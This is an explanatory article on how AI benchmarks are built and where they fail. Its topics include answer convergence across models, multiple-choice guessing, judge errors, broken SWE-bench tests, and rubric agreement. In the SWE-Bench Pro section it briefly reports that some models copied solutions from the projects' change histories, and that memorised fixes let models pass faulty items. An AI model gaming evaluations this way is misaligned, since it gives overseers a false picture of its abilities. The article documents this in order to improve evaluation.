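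People would expose the problem much faster. In a survey of American students from around 2004, 31% named oak first, so the chance that five of them would all do so is about 0.3%. Parikh compared models with those students in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The comparison is rough, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and he counted only the first. A broader group of people would probably have varied more.

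When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. Of the condiments that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers. A cluster analysis would therefore find one alternative and miss most of the others. Asking for something unusual doesn't solve this, since 44% of the answers to "Name an unusual fruit" were durian.

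The way developers train models seems to explain part of this. Parikh tested versions of one open model saved at each stage of training. Its answers matched the most common one 23% of the time before its developers trained it on example replies, and 54% afterwards. Some of that change comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. But if training pushes models from different companies towards the same words, asking more of them adds less evidence than asking the same number of independent sources would.

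Researchers disagree about how far this extends to longer answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to that work's similarity measure, a score computed by comparing whole texts. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt still passed its threshold for being alike. They also found many smaller groups of metaphors. But they don't dispute that the answers are concentrated, and in their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river.

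They also criticized the original work for having no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes some, and reports that answers from different families of models were more alike than people's answers in almost all the languages tested. For a question writer, the one-word results matter more than the dispute about essays and metaphors, because they are based on exact matches and are closest to what a short-answer benchmark collects.

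Agreement among models doesn't show that the key is correct, either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so switching to better models may not fix this. An author should follow up any rival answer the models produce, and should still do the human check if they produce none.

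### Choosing a repair

A question writer who finds another correct answer can add a constraint that rules it out, add it to the answer key, accept any answer that passes a check, or drop the question.

| Item | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tallest mountain | Add a constraint | Which mountain's summit is farthest from the Earth's centre? |
| Countries in Africa | Add a constraint | How many African states were UN members at the end of 2025? |
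| Author's forum username | Widen the key | Accept any of the three credited names |
| Four-letter body of water | Accept what passes a check | Any four-letter word that a named dictionary defines that way |
| Six-word lighthouse story | Accept what passes a check | Mark only the length and the subject |
| Continue 1, 2, 4 | Drop | None |
| Best synonym for "happy" | Drop | None |

Adding a constraint is a suitable fix when the writer had one reading in mind and can state it without giving the answer away. Often a few words are enough. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had a question about basketball players who averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". One player qualified through a season in Europe and wasn't in the answer key, so they changed the phrase to "in an NBA season". Of the 423 questions in their final set, they left 243 unchanged and narrowed 92. Narrowing was the most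 common repair, though not every change dealt with rival answers.

The choice of constraint affects what the question tests. Adding "above sea level" to the mountain question leaves one right answer but makes the question useless, since every current model will say Everest. Asking about distance from the Earth's centre at least requires a less familiar fact. For the Rabi question, the team added that he won the award "after 1942 but before 1948". That leaves only the Nobel Prize, but it looks like a fix added afterwards, and it makes the dates of Rabi's awards part of the test.

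Adding answers to the key works when there are few alternatives, the author can list them all, and each shows the same knowledge. The forum username question meets these conditions, although Chen and colleagues dropped it. The mountain question doesn't, because a key that accepted Everest, Mauna Kea and Chimborazo would give full marks to a model that didn't account for the different ways to measure a mountain's height.

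When a question has too many right answers to list, a rule can check them, as with the long prime number, but the rule has to test everything the score is supposed to measure. A program that checks the length and subject of a six-word story measures only whether a model follows instructions. Assessing the quality of the writing requires human judges or a rubric.

It is right to drop a question when every fix would spoil it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which reverses factual questions so that the original subject becomes the answer, instructs a model to reject a question if the details needed for a single answer would shift its focus or make it trivial. Stating the rule in the number sequence question would do both, because the only task left would be to add 4 and 3. The synonym question could be fixed only by adding a sentence for the word to fit into, which would make it a different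 question.

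## Multiple choice, short answers and guessing

A writer can sometimes fix a question that has several right answers by listing options. "What is the tallest mountain on Earth?" has only one sensible answer if the options are Everest, K2, Kangchenjunga and Lhotse, because the other candidates, Mauna Kea and Chimborazo, aren't listed. Marking is also easy, since the grader just compares a letter with the key. But the model is shown the right answer among the options before it replies, and a model that guesses at random will still be right a quarter of the time.

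The main alternative to multiple choice is short answers. Either a program compares them with the answer key or, as in SimpleQA, a second model called the judge does.

| Format | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Cheap to mark, with no disputes over the marking; the options help to settle what the question means | Guessing pays, and the options can give the answer away |
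| Exact short answer | Marks are repeatable, and blind guessing earns almost nothing | The program may reject a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Short answer with a judge | Paraphrases and equivalent forms can count | The judge makes mistakes, which may hurt some models more than others |

Exact answers suit numbers, dates and mathematical objects, because a program can usually convert equivalent forms into a standard one. Names and phrases often need a judge. Multiple choice makes most sense when the real task is to choose from a set of options, as when a doctor has four treatments available. It is also a reasonable fallback for a question that would otherwise need a paragraph of conditions to have only one correct answer.

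### What guessing does to a score

Suppose a model can correctly answer a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options for the rest. On average, one in m of its random picks is right, so its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m.

| | Four options | Ten options | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows 60% | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Model that knows 30% | 47.5% | 37% | 30% |
| Gap in points | 22.5 | 27 | 30 |

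If each question has m options, guessing shrinks the gap between two models' scores to 1 − 1/m of what it would be without guessing, because the weaker model has more questions to guess on. A model that knows nothing scores 1/m on average, so the chance floor is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Short-answer questions usually have a floor close to zero, and FrontierMath's rules require one below 1%.

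Inverting the formula gives the share of questions a model knows as (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m), where s is its score. A score of 70% with four options therefore corresponds to knowing (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, of the answers. This correction restores the average gap between models but doesn't remove the random variation from guessing. On 100 four-option questions, the stronger model guesses 40 times and gets 10 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼ × ¾), or about 2.7. It could easily score 67 or 73 with the same knowledge.

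Models also rarely guess blindly. If the stronger model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it scores 60 + 40/2 = 80%, and the correction gives an estimate of 73% for the share of answers it knows, when the true share is 60%. The chance of a lucky guess depends on how many options the model can't rule out, so ten options are no better than four if six of them are obviously wrong.

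### What makes a distractor work

A good distractor is definitely wrong but tempting to a model that doesn't know the answer. The best source is a mistake that someone might really make. For the number of primes below one million, the key is 78,498, and the wrong options could be:

- 78,499, which counts 1 as a prime;
- 72,382, which is one million divided by its natural logarithm, a standard estimate;
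- 9,592, which is the number of primes below 100,000.

Distractors such as −3 and 12 would be just as wrong, but any model could dismiss them. However, two of the numbers in the better set differ by one, and a guesser who knows how people write tests will suspect that one of them is the correct answer. That raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. Replacing 9,592 with 72,383 would help, because the options would then form two such pairs.

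MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU from 2024, shows what can go wrong when a model writes distractors in bulk. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on samples of both benchmarks, and the models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains only a small part of that drop. A model that knows 72% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 79% with four options and about 75% with ten.

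Harder questions and stronger distractors probably account for much of the rest, but faulty items probably do too. By Balepur and colleagues' automated count, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change". Models that got the physics right split between the two, which lowered the score for a reason unrelated to ability.

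### Finding the answer without the question

If right and wrong options differ in style, length or subject, a model can learn to tell them apart without reading the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options alone and tested it on items it hadn't seen.

| Benchmark | Chance floor | Accuracy from the options alone |
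|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

The problem is clearest in the MMLU rows, where moving to ten options lowered the expected score from blind guessing by 15 points, but a model trained on the options did slightly better than before. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and its editors specifically tried to reduce this problem. TruthfulQA v2 was also a repair, giving each question a single wrong option because a model could often find the correct answer in the original by looking for the odd one out.

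Like the result with the missing X-rays, these scores show that the cues exist, but not that an ordinary model uses them when it can also see the question. Without the special training, the same small model still got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice what random guessing would get.

Balepur and colleagues think such figures overstate the problem. Given the options of a soda can, a styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and pick the can for the right reason. They had three leading models answer from the options alone and also guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the correct answer but guessed the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, the models chose the correct answer for 83% of the items, but only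 6% of the items had a shortcut by this definition.

Separating the two cases is fair, but the lower figure leaves out statistical cues that a model picks up only through training. And a model that reconstructs the question from the options has still had help it wouldn't get if it had to produce the answer itself.

### Rules borrowed from education

Teachers have worked on these problems for a century. Frederick Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick alternative to essays, and later warned that tests built on them reduce learning to finding shortcuts. BenchMarker applies a list of 19 rules for writing such questions, which educators have used for about two decades. Some examples are:

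- the question has exactly one best answer;
- every distractor is plausible;
- all options fit the question grammatically and have similar lengths;
- the key doesn't repeat words from the question;
- numbers appear in ascending order;
- no option is "all of the above" or "none of the above".

BenchMarker uses a language model to check an item against each writing rule, and separately looks for shortcuts and for copies of the item online. Balepur and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two writing rules, which educators consider unacceptable. Benchmarks made from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those made by crowdworkers or models, but more of their items were online, often as study aids.

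These rates are rough, because the best single checker agreed with human labels on 82% of the writing-rule judgements for AI benchmarks, while a checker that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%. The flaws also vary in severity, from options out of order, which are untidy, to a second right answer, which makes the item unusable.

On average across the benchmarks, models scored 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 84% on the others. Removing the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first in the rankings and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random didn't have that effect. But Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the items against seven of the 19 rules, so items it handled poorly may have been more likely to be removed.

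Flawed items don't always fail to separate strong models from weak ones. Balepur and colleagues estimated each item's discrimination, which measures how well it separates them. They write that items with shortcuts or writing flaws have higher discrimination, but their reported averages show the opposite: 1.253 with shortcuts and 1.284 without, and 1.271 with two or more writing flaws and 1.330 without. The wording is probably a slip, and the differences are small either way.

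On ARC, a set of school science questions, however, the items with writing flaws had slightly higher discrimination than the others. Across all the benchmarks, items that were already online also had slightly higher discrimination (1.324, compared with 1.273). This may be because stronger models are better at exploiting cues or have memorised more of the web. Since a flawed item can have good statistics, someone still has to read the items to check for flaws.

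### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching. The model under test sees only the question and writes a free answer, and a judge model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on a small model's answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can already check free answers reliably. They measured how closely other ways of marking agreed with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

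| Way of marking | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Asking the model whether each option is right, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Large judge (DeepSeek v3) without the key | 0.72 |
| Very small judge (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) with the key | 0.97 |
| Large judge (DeepSeek v3) with the key | 0.98 |

Giving the judge the answer key helps far more than giving it more computing power, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. Most of the grading errors from multiple choice were cases where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer. The one-at-a-time method put the model's overall accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model got right. Similar averages therefore don't show that two methods grade individual questions the same way.

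For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues marked models' replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by hand. The better automated judges agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did. Without the options, several open models dropped in the rankings, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they have options. They tend to solve the problem first and, if their answer isn't listed, start again or work through the options.

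The method doesn't work for the many multiple-choice questions that make sense only with their options. For example, "Which of the following is a mammal?" has thousands of right answers without the list. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions with a specific, unique answer, they lost more than half, and those that remained leaned towards science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the judge with vague replies or several answers at once.

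When the answer options were removed from GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model got 60%. Chandak and colleagues infer that models may still have room to improve on benchmarks that look saturated. This finding might have been useful to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, which dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 as saturated. But the models tested were from 2025, and today's would presumably do much better.

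### When the judge is wrong

A judge has to recognise the right answer in whatever form it comes. This can be easy, as when 1/2 + √93/6 is written as (3 + √93)/6, but it can also be hard. The reference answer to one olympiad problem is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. Two mathematicians, with help from several models, confirmed that the two expressions are equal for every n.

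Both examples come from Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They revised Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, into Omni-MATH-2. They edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that an exact-answer grader can't handle, such as proofs, estimates and problems with missing diagrams. Then they had Omni-Judge, a model that the original benchmark's creators had trained for the job, and GPT-5 mini each mark five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems.

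| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first with one judge and third with the other, although the gap between it and GPT-5 under Omni-Judge was too small to be meaningful. The choice of judge mattered more on harder problems. The two judges' scores for Gemini differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 on the hardest quarter.

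The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, even though its scores under the two judges differ by only one point. For the scores to be that close, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faults in the benchmark, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

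This seems to conflict with Chandak and colleagues' finding that a very small judge is nearly perfect. Their judge probably did better because the problems were easier and the answers simpler to compare. Benchmark developers should therefore test the judge on their own hardest items, with answers from the strongest models they have.

A better judge can't make up for a wrong answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete, infinite family. GPT-5 mini, as judge, followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because the four listed pairs belong to the family.

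Judges are also bad at adjusting when a question needs a different kind of marking. In one of the estimation problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside, GPT-5 answered 143,498 and the true count was 130,348. The contest's own rule, which awards 25 points for an exact answer, would have given it 18.44 points, but the judge gave it none. When an answer can be close, the question needs a stated tolerance or partial credit. Artificial Analysis has a separate mark for such answers in its factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8 and a reply of "25" is marked partially correct.

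### Making "I don't know" worth saying

If a benchmark only counts right answers, guessing can raise a model's score but admitting ignorance can't. Penalizing wrong answers, as in the rule that Wei and colleagues describe, can make guessing lower the expected score. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong one loses t marks, a model with a chance p of being right can expect p − t(1 − p) marks from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than t/(1 + t).

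If the penalty for a wrong answer is one mark, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is three marks, only when it is more than 75% sure. On a multiple-choice question with m options, a penalty of 1/(m − 1) gives a blind guess an expected score of zero. That penalty is a third of a mark with four options and a ninth with ten.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducts one mark for each wrong answer. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and refusals count as zero.

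They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of all the model's answers are false.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although its accuracy was lower, at 36%. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the measure.

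In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. On its results page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its scores imply that it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

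Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, and Carbon was much better at abstaining when it didn't have the right answer. Which one ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With these answers, the two would tie at a penalty of a little over half a mark, and a larger penalty would put Carbon ahead.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so calculation can't settle it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the benchmark's launch that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing code.

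The newest results show the same split between knowledge and caution. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model can get one by often declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

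## Tasks with many acceptable answers

A judge model can mark short answers well when it has an answer key, but nobody can write a key for "fix this bug" or "advise this client", because good answers vary and the question's author won't foresee them all. The grading rule for such a task has to identify acceptable answers without listing them. The table gives four kinds of rule, from strictest to loosest.

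| Grading rule | What the author settles in advance | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check | The exact statement to prove | The argument |
| Set of tests | What a program must do in the tested cases | How it does it, and what it does in other cases |
| Rubric | The criteria and their weights | Borderline cases, and anything the criteria don't mention |
| Comparison of two answers | The question the judge has to answer | The judge's reasons |

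### Proofs that a computer can check

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI models on 68 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's questions, chose important, difficult ones that nobody had settled by August 2026. To pass an item, a model must submit a Lean proof that the conjecture is true or that it is false, and a program called the Lean kernel checks every step.

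Bloom couldn't have written an answer key, and even a great mathematician's guess would have been risky to rely on. For problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network always exists, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that it sometimes can't exist. The model proved this in six separate runs, and Lean verified every proof. Adamczewski and Bloom think the proofs use three different arguments.

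Accepting disproofs also keeps false conjectures solvable. Epoch AI's companion benchmark of open problems asks for a concrete object instead of a proof or disproof, so a problem is unsolvable if no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the companion benchmark's problems are unsolvable. A question that asks for a number must be rewritten to fit the prove-or-disprove format. For example, one of Erdős's favourite problems asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the prove-or-disprove benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

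To guard against cheating, the proof checker requires the submitted theorem to be identical to the benchmark's own copy, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. But it can't check whether the Lean statement matches what Erdős meant.

One of the 68 conjectures is that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. If the translation had left out "above 2", the statement would be false, because for n = 2 the sum would have to be 2, and the largest possible sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 11/6. A model could disprove the faulty statement in a few lines, the checker would correctly accept the disproof, and the benchmark would wrongly credit the model with resolving the original conjecture.

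Wording can cause trouble even without a slip like that. In an earlier project, an AI agent disproved one reading of an Erdős problem about "density" and proved another, while a third is still open. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the Lean statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain because Epoch's staff aren't Lean experts, and that they are seeking further review.

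The format also requires a model to do more than find the argument. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. A model that runs out of budget may therefore have had the right idea. In the first round, with one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures and four other models settled none. None of the five settled any of the other 66, so those items did not distinguish between them.

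### How a hidden test can reject a correct program

Benchmarks usually grade programs by running them. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its items from problems that users reported in real Python projects and the developers later fixed. The model is given the report and the old code, but not the tests, which the developers wrote for their own fix. Its fix must pass all of them, including tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

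One benchmark item concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. The task is to make pyreverse read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and show something like "a : String" in the diagram. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports this function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue report.

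| | Developers' fix | Another correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the type hints in the diagram | Yes | Yes |
| Has a function called `get_annotation` | Yes | No |
| Result | Pass | Fail, before any test of the diagram runs |

Tests can also check work that the question doesn't ask for. In one item from SymPy, an algebra library, the developers fixed three reported problems at once. The question includes only one of the reports, but the tests cover all three.

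Both items were in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI released in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 items that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

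- in 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code, like the function name above;
- in 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention;
- in 5.1%, the fault was of some other kind.

OpenAI audited only items that were hard for a strong model, so the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the faults it found alone affect 82 of the 500 items, or 16.4%. A model that solved all the remaining items and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

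Models did pass some of the faulty items, though, which is arguably worse than failing them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one, a Django task, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django's developers had added that parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or item descriptions from memory. When a test depends on an unstated name, a model that has seen the fix has a large advantage over one that solves the problem without having seen it.

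### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter analyzed the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI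 estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the prompt doesn't specify | Correct programs fail |
| The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests check | Correct programs fail |
| Tests barely check the requested feature | Incomplete programs pass |
| The prompt points to the wrong behaviour | Programs that follow the prompt fail |

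The engineers and the agents agreed less on what was wrong. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would add to the total.

The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also counts tasks that are too easy because their tests are weak. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23–25%, so the audits may not differ by much.

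If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task but no broken ones would score about 70%. The best score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks. Some of those passes could come from weak tests and others from memorized solutions. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

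OpenAI blames part of the problem on the source of the tasks, since developers write tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. It wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for benchmarks. That should help, but these prompts can leave out requirements too, as in DeepSWE. A more direct check is to have several programmers solve the task from the prompt alone, then run the tests on all their solutions. If a good solution fails, the prompt or the tests need changing.

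### Writing a rubric

No program can test whether legal advice is sound. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. The scoring follows HealthBench, a medical benchmark from the same year. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. To keep the weights consistent, the professionals first chose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level.

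Each criterion had to be correct, cover only one point and contain everything a grader needs to apply it. Most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect answer without penalising the same mistake twice.

Earlier drafts turned the vague question "What is the population of Lagos?" into a recall question. It can also become a task with many acceptable answers: "A newspaper wants to print how many people lived in Lagos State in 2006. In under 100 words, tell the editor what to print and why sources disagree." Here are three possible answers.

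- **Strong:** "Print 'between 9.1 and 17.5 million'. The federal census gave the lower figure and the state's own count the higher one. Federal money follows population, so the state gains from a high count."
- **Middling:** "The federal census found 9.1 million people, but the state government counted 17.5 million. Nobody knows which is right."
- **Weak:** "Print 9,113,605. That is exactly how many people the census found, so there is no doubt about it."

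| Criterion | Weight | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the federal census total as about 9.1 million | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the state government's count as about 17.5 million | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says that federal money or electoral districts depend on the count | +2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the editor what to print | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Presents one count as undisputed | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
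| **Total** | **out of 10** | **10** | **6** | **1** |

Because the last draft of the recall question asked for the exact census total, the weak answer would have earned full marks and the strong answer would have failed for rounding.

The third line of this rubric is too narrow. An answer could explain the dispute by pointing out that a tribunal annulled the census results in most of the state's local areas. That is at least as good a reason as money, but it would earn nothing on that line. The rubric's author could widen the line to accept either reason. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, asked its expert reviewers to look for valid alternative solutions, as well as unclear and redundant criteria. They recommended 3,842 changes to a pool of 32,274 criteria. The reviewers for *ProfBench* (2025), whose criteria came from people with doctorates, MBAs or similar experience, found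 fault more often, marking 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

Rubrics also depend on who writes them. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three experts independently wrote rubrics for the same questions, using the same business cases and model solutions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Someone else's Lagos rubric might give two points for saying that the census counted people present rather than usual residents, and none for the point about money. The strong answer would then score 8.

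### How often experts agree when they use a rubric

Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review each criterion in their rubrics, and these experts judged 93.9% of the criteria valid. But when two experts used the rubrics to mark models' answers to 101 of the tasks, their agreement was only 0.589 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). It is easier to agree that good advice should mention a risk than on whether a particular paragraph mentions it adequately.

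Two of the three judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at 0.603 and 0.605, so those models are reasonable substitutes for an expert. This agreement doesn't make the marks more certain, because the experts' own marks are the standard.

Agreement between human graders varies widely across benchmarks. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators with doctoral-level training decided whether research reports satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and their agreement was 0.841. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of instructors marked students' research proposals and peer reviews, and their agreement was 0.198 on a similar scale. This is partly because some criteria got nearly the same mark every time, and this kind of measure is lower when marks vary little. But the instructors agreed least about motivation, approach and methodology, which are the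 most important parts of a research proposal.

### Comparing two answers

Comparing two answers requires no criteria, since the judge just picks the better one. Chatbot Arena collects such votes from the public, but this is slow and expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a cheap automatic version designed to still tell similar models apart.

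To build Arena-Hard-Auto, the BenchBuilder pipeline used a language model to read 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and count how many of seven qualities each one had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. It discarded prompts with fewer than six, along with whole topics that scored poorly, and drew 500 prompts from 250 of the remaining topics. Although the prompts weren't selected by testing which ones separated models, the stronger model's lead generally grew as the prompts' scores rose in the pairs of models tested.

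A judge model then compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. It was given each pair of answers in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Li and colleagues measured separation as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For 20 leading models of the time, separation was 87.4% on their benchmark and 22.6% on the older MT-Bench. Some of that difference comes from having more prompts, 500 instead of 160.

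A benchmark has to rank models in the right order as well as separate them. Li and colleagues repeated the selection on another collection of chats and compared the result with 250 prompts drawn at random. The random prompts separated 75.6% of model pairs, not far below the 86.7% for the selected ones, but their confident rankings agreed much less with those from people's votes. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the random prompts scored 0.36 and the selected ones 0.89.

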